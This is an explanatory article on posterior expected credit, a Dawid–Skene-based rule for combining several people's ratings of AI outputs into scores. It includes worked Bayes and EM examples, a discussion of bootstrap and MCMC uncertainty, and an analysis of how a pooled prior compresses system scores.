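# Posterior expected credit: combining human ratings of AI outputs without discarding uncertainty

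## Human ratings of AI outputs and how they are combined

Posterior expected credit is a rule for combining several people's ratings of an AI output into one number. It estimates how reliable each rater is, calculates how probable each quality level is given the ratings, and awards the average credit weighted by those probabilities. The name comes from *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. A common and much simpler alternative is to count the votes and keep the rating with the most.

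Researchers use human ratings to compare AI systems on tasks that have no answer key, such as summaries, advice or conversation. A rater reads an item, which is one prompt and one system's response to it, and picks a label. Depending on the task, the label is either a yes or no, such as whether the source article supports a given sentence, or a step on a scale such as incorrect, partly correct and correct. Raters may also see two systems' responses side by side and choose the better one or declare a tie. The human votes for MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, are side-by-side comparisons, which Bonagiri and colleagues converted into three levels of correctness.

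An evaluator combines the labels on each item into a credit, such as 0, 0.5 or 1. A system's score is the mean credit over its items, and the evaluator ranks systems by score. When raters vote on pairs of outputs, the evaluator can instead fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and uses the difference between two strengths to predict how often one system will beat the other. *OSCAR* (2026) uses this model to build a human reference ranking from 1,689 MT-Bench votes.

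Every rater makes mistakes, so evaluators usually collect several ratings of each item and hope that averaging them will reduce bias and variance, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) describe in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. In the MT-Bench data that Bonagiri and colleagues analysed, 65 raters gave about seven ratings to each of 960 responses from six systems. Pairwise agreement was 53 per cent, and the raters agreed unanimously on 16.6 per cent of the responses. For the rest, the result can depend on how the evaluator combines the labels.

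### Why raters disagree

Some raters are careless. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) analysed labels from 762 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who had judged whether documents were relevant to search queries. Of the 16 workers whose records it plotted, the two busiest had supplied 3,255 and 7,438 labels. One of the two had answered "irrelevant" every time and the other "relevant".

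Raters who pay full attention can still apply different standards. Pullin and colleagues reanalysed a set of X-ray readings in which five dentists judged whether teeth had decayed. They estimate that the fifth dentist caught 91 per cent of the decayed teeth but also saw decay in 31 per cent of the healthy ones. The other four caught between 41 and 71 per cent of the decayed teeth and wrongly reported decay in at most 10 per cent of the healthy ones. For 789 teeth, only the fifth dentist reported decay. This looks like a lower threshold for reporting decay rather than carelessness. AI judges, which are AI models that rate in place of people, differ in the same way. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) models a lenient judge as one with low thresholds, so the same raw rating from two judges can indicate different quality.

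Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Suppose a prompt asks for a short summary and the response leaves out a minor finding. One competent rater marks it correct because it is short, another marks it partly correct because it is incomplete, and ten more raters would not settle the matter. This lasting disagreement among competent raters is ambiguity, which differs from difficulty, where a right answer exists but good raters often miss it. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) presents a rating model for items that vary in difficulty. The 1979 model on which posterior expected credit is based has no term for difficulty.

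An evaluator would like to ignore careless raters, correct for strict ones and let real ambiguity show in the score, but carelessness, strictness and ambiguity can all produce the same split of votes. According to its plain-language summary, *STABLEVAL* presents a method that distinguishes ambiguous items from rater mistakes. This is hard to do with a model that assumes every item has a single true level of quality.

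### What a majority vote throws away

Majority vote gives each response the label that most of its raters chose. If three of five raters call a response correct and two call it incorrect, it counts as correct and earns a credit of 1, the same as a response that all five call correct. A system that gets a 3-to-2 vote for correct on every response therefore receives the same score as one that gets a 5-to-0 vote on every response.

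Vote share, the fraction of an item's raters who chose a label, preserves the difference between the split item (0.6) and the unanimous one (1). It also varies less when the panel changes. If only three of the split item's five raters had been available, the majority label would flip in the three of ten possible trios that contain both dissenters, and the credit would drop from 1 to 0. Across the ten trios, vote share ranges from one third to 1 and averages 0.6. Bonagiri and colleagues argue against majority vote largely on the basis of such near-ties, where one absent rater can change the label.

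Vote share has its own blind spot, since it counts the two busiest workers in Carpenter's plot exactly as it counts careful ones.

### Bayes' rule in words

Bayes' rule can account for which rater gave which label. It takes the probability of each level before anyone rated the item and multiplies it by the probability that these raters would have given these labels if that level were the true one. The results, rescaled to add up to one, are the posterior.

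Suppose that half of all responses are correct and that, on the same 3-to-2 item, the three raters who said "correct" are right 60 per cent of the time and the two dissenters 90 per cent. If the response is correct, the chance of these votes is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.00216. If it is incorrect, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.05184. The second figure is 24 times the first, so the posterior probability of "correct" is 1 in 25. With a credit of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the posterior expected credit is also 1/25, or 0.04.

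| Votes for "correct" | Raters' accuracy | Majority vote | Vote share | Posterior expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | all 70% | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3 of 5 | all 70% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 3 of 5 | majority 60%, dissenters 90% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Even with five equally good raters, the posterior differs from the vote share. When Carpenter plotted one against the other in his data, the two rose together, but the posteriors clustered much closer to 0 and 1. The rule also gives no weight to a worker who answers "relevant" to everything. That worker's label is equally likely whether or not the document is relevant, so it multiplies both sides by the same factor and cancels.

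The result depends heavily on assuming that the raters' errors are independent and that their accuracies, 60 and 90 per cent, are known. In practice, a model has to estimate those accuracies from the pattern of agreement among the raters, usually without an answer key. If the estimates are wrong, the posterior can assign high probability to the wrong answer. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses such posteriors to flag risky verdicts by AI judges, cautions that a confidently wrong posterior will look safe.

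### Comparing two rankings

To measure how far two rankings agree, Bonagiri and colleagues use Kendall's tau-b, a standard statistic that works through the systems pair by pair:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_1)(P-T_2)}}$$

Here P is the number of pairs, C is the number of pairs both rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of ties in the first and second rankings.

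Suppose a full panel of raters ranks four systems, from best to worst, as A, B, C, D, and a smaller panel ranks them as A, C, B, D. The panels agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on the order of B and C, so tau-b is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the smaller panel had tied B with C, tau-b would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. Without ties, tau-b is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings.

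Tau-b ignores the size of the gaps between systems. Swapping two nearly equal systems lowers it as much as swapping two that everyone thought were far apart. It is also coarse when there are few systems. With only two, there is a single pair, so tau-b is either 1 or −1, and a tie leaves it undefined.

Other AI evaluations also use tau-b. *DAComp* (2025), a test of AI systems that work with data, uses it to report how closely a leaderboard's order stays the same when the AI judge changes. *DSAEval* (2026), a similar test for data science, reports a tau-b of 0.773 for the agreement between people and a pair of AI judges on the order of outputs. If there were no ties, this would mean that they ordered about 89 in 100 pairs of outputs the same way. Bonagiri and colleagues use tau-b to measure ranking stability, which is how closely the ranking from a random subset of the raters matches the ranking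 from all of them.

### From anaesthetists to AI systems

The model behind the rule comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) estimate how often individual observers err when nobody knows a patient's true condition. In their example, five anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and graded fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. One of the five graded every form three times, some weeks apart, for a total of 315 ratings. The EM algorithm fits the model by alternating between estimating the patients' probable true grades and estimating the anaesthetists' error rates until both settle.

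The 1979 output included probabilities for each patient's true grade, although Bonagiri and colleagues describe this as a method for recovering one label per item, and many people use it that way. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, reprinted the probabilities for four patients. Three patients have 1.00 on a single grade, and the fourth has 0.99 and 0.01. Swartz and colleagues called these estimates unrealistically accurate. For example, four of patient 36's seven ratings were 3 and three were 4, yet the 1979 fit put all of the probability on grade 4. When Swartz and colleagues refitted the data with six combinations of prior assumptions and constraints on the error rates, grade 3 was the most probable each time, with a probability between 0.60 and 0.98. They add that Dawid and Skene had themselves noted that the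 EM algorithm can settle on a solution that is only locally the best.

With nearly all the probability on one grade, averaging over the grades would have given almost the same answer as picking the most probable one. The two methods give clearly different answers only when the fit leaves some doubt. Patient 3, for example, had four ratings of 2 and three of 1. The 1979 fit put a probability of 1.00 on grade 2, while a Bayesian refit by Pullin and colleagues put 0.62 on grade 2 and 0.38 on grade 1. If the grades serve as scores, the expected score falls from 2 to 1.62. For 40 of the 45 patients, however, the refit also left almost no doubt.

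Posterior averaging was in use by 2011. Carpenter did his analysis for the software company LingPipe's entry in the crowdsourcing track of TREC, a long-running evaluation of search technology. The task was to estimate relevance for 19,033 pairs of a query and a document from the workers' labels. He submitted three sets of estimates. One used the posterior average, so that a document might be 0.72 relevant, and the other two rounded it to 0 or 1. If the credit is 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant, the unrounded estimates are posterior expected credit, though not under that name.

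Carpenter chose the average because it minimises expected squared error. He doubted that it would help under the track's own measures, which were precision (the share of documents marked relevant that are relevant) and recall (the share of relevant documents that the system finds). In a small simulation, he got 0.75 on both with rounding and 0.66 without. Whether to round therefore depends on whether the evaluator wants to minimise squared error or score well on precision and recall.

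*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied the Dawid–Skene model to AI judges to estimate the win rate, the share of prompts on which people would prefer one system's output to another's. An imperfect judge distorts this estimate. If a system's true win rate is 80 per cent and the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, whichever output is better, the measured win rate will be 62 per cent. Gao and colleagues fitted a Bayesian version of the model to the verdicts of several judges and used the mean or the peak of the resulting distribution as their estimate of the win rate, so they averaged at the level of the system, not item by item.

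Without any human labels, the peak came closer to the human win rate than the raw count did on three of six datasets, tied on one and did worse on two. On HANNA, a collection of stories, the error rose from 0.079 to 0.132. The judges there were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which matched human preferences in only 61 to 68 per cent of comparisons across the story and summary datasets. These results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would do with today's much stronger judges.

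*STABLEVAL* followed in May 2026. It uses Dawid and Skene's model, with prior assumptions that keep the estimates away from extremes, and scores each item with Carpenter's average, extended to graded credit such as 0, 0.5 and 1. Bonagiri and colleagues gave this score a new name and had a new goal. They focus less on how close each label is to the truth than on whether the ranking of systems stays the same when the raters change. In their experiments, "Dawid–Skene" means the hard label, which keeps only the most probable level and discards the other probabilities. Both methods model the raters, so comparing them mostly tests the averaging, while the comparison with majority vote also tests the modelling.

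Ahn wrote in December 2026 that most ensembles of AI judges average their members' scores or take a majority vote.

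## How posterior expected credit is computed

The worked examples so far assumed that each rater's accuracy was known. Bonagiri and colleagues use Dawid and Skene's model and the EM algorithm to estimate the raters' reliability and the items' probable levels together. They then calculate the credits and system scores and put an interval around each score.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The true levels in Dawid and Skene's model run from 0 to K − 1. With K = 3, they might be incorrect, partly correct and correct. The prior $\mu_c$ is the share of items whose true level is c. The confusion matrix entry $\pi_r[c,o]$ is the probability that rater r reports label o when the true level is c, so each row adds up to 1. A strict rater's row for correct responses might be 0.05, 0.35, 0.60, which means the rater labels 5 per cent of them incorrect, 35 per cent partly correct and 60 per cent correct.

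A rater's full matrix holds more information than a single reliability weight. Suppose a rater recognises every incorrect response but only half of the correct ones. When this rater reports "correct", the response must be correct, but a report of "incorrect" only doubles the odds that it is incorrect. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a heavily biased rater can supply as much information as a more accurate one, and they reject weighted voting for this reason.

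The 1979 model has no term for item difficulty, so a rater's matrix is the same for every item. Han and colleagues add terms for difficulty, guessing and discriminativeness (how sharply an item separates good raters from poor ones). The 1979 model also assumes that, given an item's true level, one rater's mistakes are independent of another's.

### How agreement reveals accuracy

That independence assumption is what makes it possible to estimate accuracy without an answer key. Take three raters, A, B and C, and a set of responses of which half are correct and half incorrect. Suppose each rater is equally accurate on both kinds. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their accuracies are a and b, they agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the items. This rearranges to

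$$2\times\text{agreement}-1=(2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Suppose A and B agree on 52 per cent of the items, and C agrees with each of them on 58 per cent. The left-hand side is then 0.04 for A and B and 0.16 for each pair that includes C. Multiplying the two 0.16s and dividing by 0.04 gives 0.64, the square of C's factor. C's factor is therefore 0.8, so C's accuracy is 90 per cent. The same arithmetic gives A and B an accuracy of 60 per cent each.

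These estimates can be fragile. If A and B had happened to agree on 54 per cent of the items instead of 52, C's estimated accuracy would have been 78 per cent, and A's and B's 64 per cent. A chance deviation of two points is common with 600 shared items. The estimates are this sensitive because A and B are not much better than a coin toss. If all three raters were 90 per cent accurate, the same error would lower C's estimate only to 89 per cent.

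The sign is also ambiguous, since the square root of 0.64 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The labels fit just as well if C is wrong 90 per cent of the time, A and B are also wrong more often than right, and the true levels "correct" and "incorrect" are swapped. A fit that settled on this solution would invert every credit, a problem statisticians call label switching. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, address it by checking the fitted levels against items with known answers, about five per level. Bonagiri and colleagues rely on the starting values.

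### Starting values

The algorithm begins by giving each item its majority label, $\hat z_i$, and setting the prior to the share of items with each label:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat z_i=c]$$

N is the number of items, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The algorithm makes no further use of the majority labels. It then gives every rater the same near-identity confusion matrix:

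$$\pi_r=(1-\epsilon)\,I_K+\frac{\epsilon}{K}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$$

Here $I_K$ is the identity matrix (1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere), $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$ is a K-by-K matrix of ones, and ε is a small number. With three levels and ε = 0.1, each rater starts with a 93 per cent chance of reporting the true level and a 3 per cent chance of reporting each other level.

The fit starts by assuming that all raters are accurate, and equally so. A vote of "correct" therefore initially counts as evidence that the item is correct, and the first pass is close to a majority vote. With two levels, ε = 0.1 and an even prior, an item with two votes for "correct" and one against starts with a 0.95 probability of being correct. Later passes can reverse this result as the estimates for the three raters diverge.

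### The E-step

Each pass has two halves. The E-step holds the prior and the confusion matrices fixed and applies Bayes' rule to every item:

$$\gamma_{ic}=\frac{\mu_c\prod_{r\in R_i}\pi_r[c,y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'}\mu_{c'}\prod_{r\in R_i}\pi_r[c',y_{ir}]}$$

$R_i$ is the set of raters who labelled item i, $y_{ir}$ is the label that rater r gave it, and c′ runs over all the levels. The result, $\gamma_{ic}$, is the posterior probability that item i's true level is c.

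Suppose the current estimates are as in the agreement example, with A and B 60 per cent accurate, C 90 per cent accurate and a prior of 0.5. On one item, A and B say "correct" and C says "incorrect".

- If the response is correct, the product is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018.
- If it is incorrect, the product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072.

The two products add up to 0.090, so the posterior probability of "correct" is 0.018/0.090, or 0.2. Majority vote gives this item a credit of 1, while the hard Dawid–Skene label, "incorrect", gives it 0. Its posterior expected credit is 0.2.

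Each "correct" from a 60 per cent rater multiplies the odds by 1.5, and C's "incorrect" divides them by 9, so it would take six raters like A and B to outweigh C.

The prior can affect the posterior as much as the raters do. Passonneau and Carpenter give a two-category example in which two raters choose category 1 and a more accurate third chooses category 2. Only 20 per cent of items belong to category 1, and the posterior probability of category 1 is 0.11. With an even prior, the same labels and matrices would give 0.34. *STABLEVAL* pools the prior across the items of all systems, which affects systems that are much better or worse than average.

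### The M-step

The M-step does the reverse. It holds the posteriors fixed and re-estimates the prior and the confusion matrices, treating an item with a posterior of 0.2 for "correct" as one fifth of a correct item and four fifths of an incorrect one. The prior becomes

$$\mu_c\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i\gamma_{ic}+\alpha_\mu-1}{N+K(\alpha_\mu-1)}$$

For the confusion matrices, the algorithm first counts how often rater r reported label o on items of level c, with each item counted in fractions:

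$$N_{rco}=\sum_{i:\,r\in R_i}\gamma_{ic}\,\mathbf{1}[y_{ir}=o]$$

It then divides each count by the total for its row:

$$\pi_r[c,o]\leftarrow\frac{N_{rco}+\alpha_\pi-1}{\sum_{o'}N_{rco'}+K(\alpha_\pi-1)}$$

The published algorithm sums this last denominator over true levels instead of reported labels o′. That must be a misprint, because the rows of the matrix would then not add up to 1.

The constants $\alpha_\mu$ and $\alpha_\pi$ come from Dirichlet priors, which are a standard way to state prior assumptions about probabilities that add up to 1. In these formulas they act as imaginary observations. A value of 1 adds nothing, and a value of 2 adds one count to every cell. A value below 1 subtracts from the counts, and Pullin and colleagues report trouble with optimisation when some of the prior's parameters fall below 1. Adding counts prevents estimates of zero. If a rater has never called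 a correct response incorrect, the unsmoothed estimate of that probability is 0, and an "incorrect" from that rater then rules out "correct", however many other raters report it.

Four items are enough to show one update. The posteriors below come from the same accuracies and prior as before.

| Item | A | B | C | Posterior for "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | incorrect | 0.200 |
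| 2 | correct | correct | correct | 0.953 |
| 3 | correct | incorrect | correct | 0.900 |
| 4 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | 0.047 |

The posteriors add up to 2.1, so the four items count as 2.1 correct responses and 1.9 incorrect ones. Without smoothing, the new prior for "correct" is 2.1/4, or 0.525. C said "correct" on items 2 and 3, which account for 1.853 of the 2.1 correct responses, so C's estimated accuracy on correct responses is 1.853/2.1, or 0.88. C said "incorrect" on items 1 and 4, which account for 1.753 of the 1.9 incorrect responses, so C's estimated accuracy on incorrect responses is 1.753/1.9, or 0.92.

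If both constants are 2, the prior becomes 3.1/6, or 0.52, and C's two accuracies drop to 2.853/4.1 and 2.753/3.9, or 0.70 and 0.71. The extra counts move every row towards equal probabilities, and the effect is large with only four items. After the same update for A and B, the next E-step gives item 1 a posterior of 0.25 without smoothing and 0.43 with it, so the hard label is "incorrect" in both cases.

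The smoothing constants can change the credit considerably when raters have labelled few items. Bonagiri and colleagues do not state the values of $\alpha_\mu$, $\alpha_\pi$ or ε, but one of their results puts a limit on $\alpha_\pi$. In their reanalysis of QAGS, a set of summary sentences that raters had marked as supported or not supported by the source article, the best rater's estimated accuracy was 99.9 per cent. If they had added a full count to every cell, a rater would have needed more than 1,000 labels without a mistake to reach that figure. QAGS has only 953 responses, so they must have added less than a full count.

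### When the loop stops

The algorithm alternates the two steps until the log-likelihood stops improving:

$$\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{c}\mu_c\prod_{r\in R_i}\pi_r[c,y_{ir}]$$

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model, with its current estimates, assigns to all the labels. No pass can lower it if smoothing is off. Smoothing changes the guarantee to cover the sum of the log-likelihood and the logarithm of the Dirichlet priors, so the log-likelihood alone can fall slightly. The paper does not state how small an improvement must be for the loop to end.

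Dawid and Skene called EM "slow but sure". It reliably increases the likelihood, but it may reach only a local maximum. Bonagiri and colleagues checked convergence by tracking the log-likelihood, which shows that EM has stopped improving but not whether it has reached the global maximum.

### From posterior to credit

Once the loop has stopped, the algorithm calculates each item's credit:

$$\text{credit}(i)=\sum_{c=0}^{K-1}\gamma_{ic}\,v(c)$$

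The credit function v assigns a value to each level, for example 0 for incorrect, 0.5 for partly correct and 1 for correct. If the posterior is 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35 for these three levels, the credit is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1, or 0.475. A hard label would score the same item as

$$\text{hard}(i)=v\!\left(\arg\max_c\gamma_{ic}\right)$$

where arg max picks the level with the highest posterior. Here that is "incorrect", and the credit is 0.

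This is the only difference between the two methods. They can share the model, the starting values, both steps of the loop and the final posteriors, so an evaluator who already fits the Dawid–Skene model needs only one more line of code. *Learning from Crowds with Crowd-Kit* (Ustalov, Pavlichenko and Tseitlin, 2021) describes a Python library that fits the model and returns one label per item, on the assumption that each item has exactly one correct label. The library can also report the posterior probabilities, which are all the credit formula needs.

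In the same notation, the system score is

$$S(s)=\frac{1}{|I_s|}\sum_{i\in I_s}\text{credit}(i)$$

$I_s$ is the set of items from system s, and $|I_s|$ is the number of those items. If the four items in the table all came from one system, its score before the update would be 0.75 by majority vote, 0.50 by hard label and 0.525 by posterior expected credit.

The fit does not use the credit function, so an evaluator can change it without running the loop again. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores 0.806, 0.847 and 0.888 when the credit for the middle level is 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Each increase of 0.25 in that credit raises the score by 0.041, so GPT-4's responses have an average posterior probability of about 0.16 on the middle level. This probability cannot be worked out from the expected credit alone, because when the middle level's credit is 0.5, an item that is certainly partly correct gets the same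 expected credit as one that is equally likely to be correct or incorrect.

### What the intervals cover

Bonagiri and colleagues use the bootstrap to report a 95 per cent interval for each score. For a system with 160 items, the algorithm draws 160 of them at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and averages their credits. It does this 1,000 times and takes the interval from the spread of the averages. If the credits have a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval is the score plus or minus about 0.05.

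The interval shows how much the score might change with a different sample of prompts of the same kind. It also reflects stray mistakes on single items, because these add to the spread of the credits. But it leaves out all uncertainty about how reliable the raters are, because the algorithm draws from credits it has already calculated, without resampling the raters or refitting the prior or the confusion matrices.

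That uncertainty can be large. In the agreement example, a two-point deviation in how often A and B agreed lowered C's estimated accuracy from 90 to 78 per cent. With the new estimates for all three raters, the posterior for the item on which C disagreed with A and B rises from 0.20 to 0.47. Every other item with the same pattern of labels would shift in the same way, so averaging over many items does not cancel the error, and the bootstrap does not reveal it.

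An evaluator could capture part of the missing uncertainty by refitting the model on each resampled set of items. The evaluator would also have to resample raters to measure how much the score depends on who was on the panel. Either approach requires a thousand fits instead of one.

The algorithm also resamples each system's items separately, even when all the systems answered the same prompts, as in MT-Bench. A hard prompt tends to lower every system's credit, which widens each system's interval but has little effect on the gap between two systems. To test the gap, it would be better to resample prompts and calculate the difference between the two systems each time. The algorithm also treats the two turns of each MT-Bench conversation as separate items, so the intervals are too narrow if a system that does badly on the first turn tends to do badly on the second. Passonneau and Carpenter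 give the same warning about any interval that assumes independent items.

### Full Bayesian fitting

Bonagiri and colleagues describe their model as Bayesian, and it does have priors. But EM returns a single best value for each parameter, and the E-step then plugs these values in as if they were certain. A full Bayesian fit keeps a whole distribution of plausible values instead. The R package rater, by Pullin and colleagues, does this by default with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that draws many sets of parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are given the labels and the priors. The package applies the E-step formula to each draw and averages the results:

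$$P(z_i=c\mid y)\approx\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma_{ic}^{(t)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the item's true level, y is the set of all labels, T is the number of draws, and $\gamma_{ic}^{(t)}$ is the posterior calculated from draw t. Posterior expected credit can use these averaged probabilities instead of the plug-in ones. An evaluator can also calculate every system's score within each draw. The spread of those scores shows the uncertainty about the raters, which the bootstrap leaves out.

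Pullin and colleagues fitted the anaesthetists' data both ways, with the same priors. The table shows the five patients whose grades were least certain in the MCMC fit, with the expected grade calculated from the probabilities:

| Patient | Plug-in fit | MCMC fit | Expected grade, plug-in | Expected grade, MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | grade 3: 1.00 | grade 3: 0.98, grade 4: 0.02 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
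| 3 | grade 1: 0.02, grade 2: 0.98 | grade 1: 0.38, grade 2: 0.62 | 1.98 | 1.62 |
| 12 | grade 2: 1.00 | grade 2: 0.87, grade 3: 0.12, grade 4: 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.14 |
| 36 | grade 3: 1.00 | grade 3: 0.78, grade 4: 0.22 | 3.00 | 3.22 |
| 38 | grade 2: 1.00 | grade 2: 0.70, grade 3: 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

Each patient's most probable grade is the same in both columns, so a hard label would not change, but the expected grade changes by up to 0.36. Patient 36 shows why plug-in certainty calls for caution, since the 1979 fit gave grade 4 just as high a probability.

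The confusion matrices are part of the explanation. Only about 7 per cent of the patients, roughly three people, belong to grade 4. The plug-in fit estimates that the first anaesthetist recognises 97 per cent of grade 4 cases, while the average over the MCMC draws is 69 per cent. With so few patients, a wide range of values is plausible, and the most probable value is near the top of that range. Using only that value treats the anaesthetist's labels as stronger evidence than the data justify.

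The priors in rater also differ from those in *STABLEVAL*. By default, each row of a rater's matrix starts with the equivalent of eight imaginary labels, 60 per cent of them correct, which amounts to a mild assumption that raters are better than chance. *STABLEVAL* adds the same amount to every cell, whether the cell counts correct or incorrect labels.

With plenty of data, the choice of fitting method matters less. In a study of word meanings, Passonneau and Carpenter collected 20 to 25 labels for each of about 1,000 sentences per word. They fitted the model using EM with very weak smoothing and report that Bayesian averages give similar results. They add that a full Bayesian fit would also have measured the uncertainty of the estimates, which they considered substantial even with that much data.

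A full Bayesian fit does not cure overfitting by itself, either. Paun and colleagues fitted six rating models this way and tested how well each predicted held-back labels. On a small dataset of 177 items and 34 raters, the Dawid–Skene model did worst. A hierarchical version, which pulls each rater's estimates towards the group average, gave the held-back labels about 1.75 times as much probability per item. On a much larger dataset from an online game, they compared the inferred labels with an answer key, and Dawid–Skene did better, with 94 per cent right against 89 per cent for the hierarchical version. They attribute this to the game having a handful of very good players and many poor ones, so that pulling everyone towards one average did harm.

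Pullin and colleagues recommend MCMC for most datasets. They see a use for plug-in fits when the dataset is very large or when someone has to fit many models. Measuring ranking stability requires fitting many models, one for every subset of raters.

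## Theory: how accurate the system scores are

Posterior expected credit is easy to justify for grading a single response, but harder to justify when an evaluator averages the credits into a system score, because the usual version uses the same prior for all systems.

### Grading one response

Let V be the credit that a response's true level would earn, and let c be the credit the evaluator awards. Given the ratings y, the expected squared error is

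$$E[(V-c)^2\mid y]=\mathrm{Var}(V\mid y)+\big(E[V\mid y]-c\big)^2$$

The evaluator can change only the second term, which is zero when c equals the posterior mean. Posterior expected credit is that mean, so no other credit has a smaller expected squared error. In the earlier three-level example, the credit of 0.475 has an expected squared error of 0.19, compared with 0.41 for the hard label's credit of 0.

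The best credit depends on how errors are counted. Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, notes that the most probable value is best if all wrong answers count equally. An evaluator who only wants to name the right level as often as possible should therefore use the hard label.

The guarantee also requires a correct model, and it applies to a response picked at random from the pool the prior describes. An evaluator who scores systems knows which system wrote each response, but a pooled prior leaves this information out.

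### Why a pooled prior pulls scores together

Bonagiri and colleagues do not derive how pooling affects the scores, but it follows from their model in a few steps. Take two levels, incorrect and correct, with credits of 0 and 1. Assume that the confusion matrices are known and that every system's responses go to the same mix of raters, in the same numbers. Let p be a system's true success rate, the share of its responses that are correct. Let m be the success rate across all systems' responses, which is also the pooled prior.

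If correct responses earn an average credit of $a_1$ and incorrect ones $a_0$, a system with many responses scores $p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0$. Over the whole pool, the average posterior equals the prior, so $m\,a_1+(1-m)\,a_0=m$. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

$$\text{score}=m+s\,(p-m),\qquad s=a_1-a_0=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\gamma)}{m(1-m)}$$

Here s is the slope of the line, and Var(γ) is the variance of the posterior for "correct" across the pool. The slope is 1 only if the ratings leave no doubt about any item. Otherwise it is below 1, and every score moves towards m. Rating more responses does not raise the slope, which depends only on the pooled rate and on how informative the ratings of each response are.

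*Exact fit of simple finite mixture models* (Tasche, 2014) gives the same line for a different problem, forecasting how many borrowers will default. If a bank calculates each borrower's default probability using last year's default rate and then averages the probabilities, it will underestimate how much the default rate has changed since last year.

The majority-vote score is also linear in $p$. If the majority labels a share $t$ of the correct responses and a share $u$ of the incorrect ones as "correct", the score is $u+(t-u)\,p$. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, discusses this bias for classifiers in general and finds that counting their labels without a correction works only if the share of positive cases has hardly changed since training.

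Any fixed rule for turning an item's labels into a credit gives a score that is linear in p. With two levels and the same mix of raters for every system, any such rule with a positive slope therefore ranks the systems correctly once there are enough responses. The rules differ in how far their scores are from the true success rates and in how many responses they need to rank the systems correctly.

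### Three raters who are 80 per cent accurate

Suppose three raters label every response, each is right 80 per cent of the time on both levels, and m is 0.5. The possible votes are:

| Votes for "correct" | Chance if correct | Chance if incorrect | Posterior for "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 0.985 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.096 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.200 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.015 |

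Weighting each posterior by its probability gives an average credit of 0.8306 for correct responses and 0.1694 for incorrect ones, so the slope is 0.661. The majority is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, so the slope for majority vote is 0.896 − 0.104 = 0.792.

A system that is right 90 per cent of the time then scores 0.765 (0.5 + 0.661 × 0.4) by posterior expected credit and 0.817 by majority vote. Both scores are too low. With 160 responses, a 95 per cent bootstrap interval around the credit score would run from about 0.72 to 0.81, entirely below the true 0.90.

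This happens even though the credit is more accurate on individual responses. Its mean squared error per response is 0.085, against 0.104 for majority vote, for both the 90 per cent system and the pool. But the credit is too low by an average of 0.169 on correct responses and too high by the same amount on incorrect ones. These errors cancel when half the responses are correct. When nine in ten are correct, most of the errors are underestimates, and the score is 0.135 too low. Majority vote makes larger but rarer errors, which leave its score 0.083 too low.

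The credit is less noisy than majority vote, so it has the smaller expected squared error when there are few responses, but majority vote has the smaller error when there are enough of them. For the 90 per cent system, this happens from the fifth response onwards. For a system that is right 55 per cent of the time, close to the pooled rate, the credit has the smaller error until there are about 470 responses.

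With equally good raters and an even prior, the hard Dawid–Skene label is the same as the majority label, so the comparison applies to it too. When m is 0.5, the slope for the hard label is at least as steep as the slope for the credit with any panel. Let x be 2γ − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The slope for the credit is the average of x² across the pool, and the slope for the hard label is the average of |x|, which is never smaller. This may help explain why the hard label came closer than the credit to the true system scores in all the simulations by Bonagiri and colleagues.

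### What the smoother credit gains

A flatter line doesn't make ranking harder if the noise shrinks proportionally more. To tell two systems apart, an evaluator needs the gap between their scores to be large compared with the random variation from response to response. The number of responses needed is inversely proportional to the squared slope divided by the variance of a single credit, so this ratio is the useful measure.

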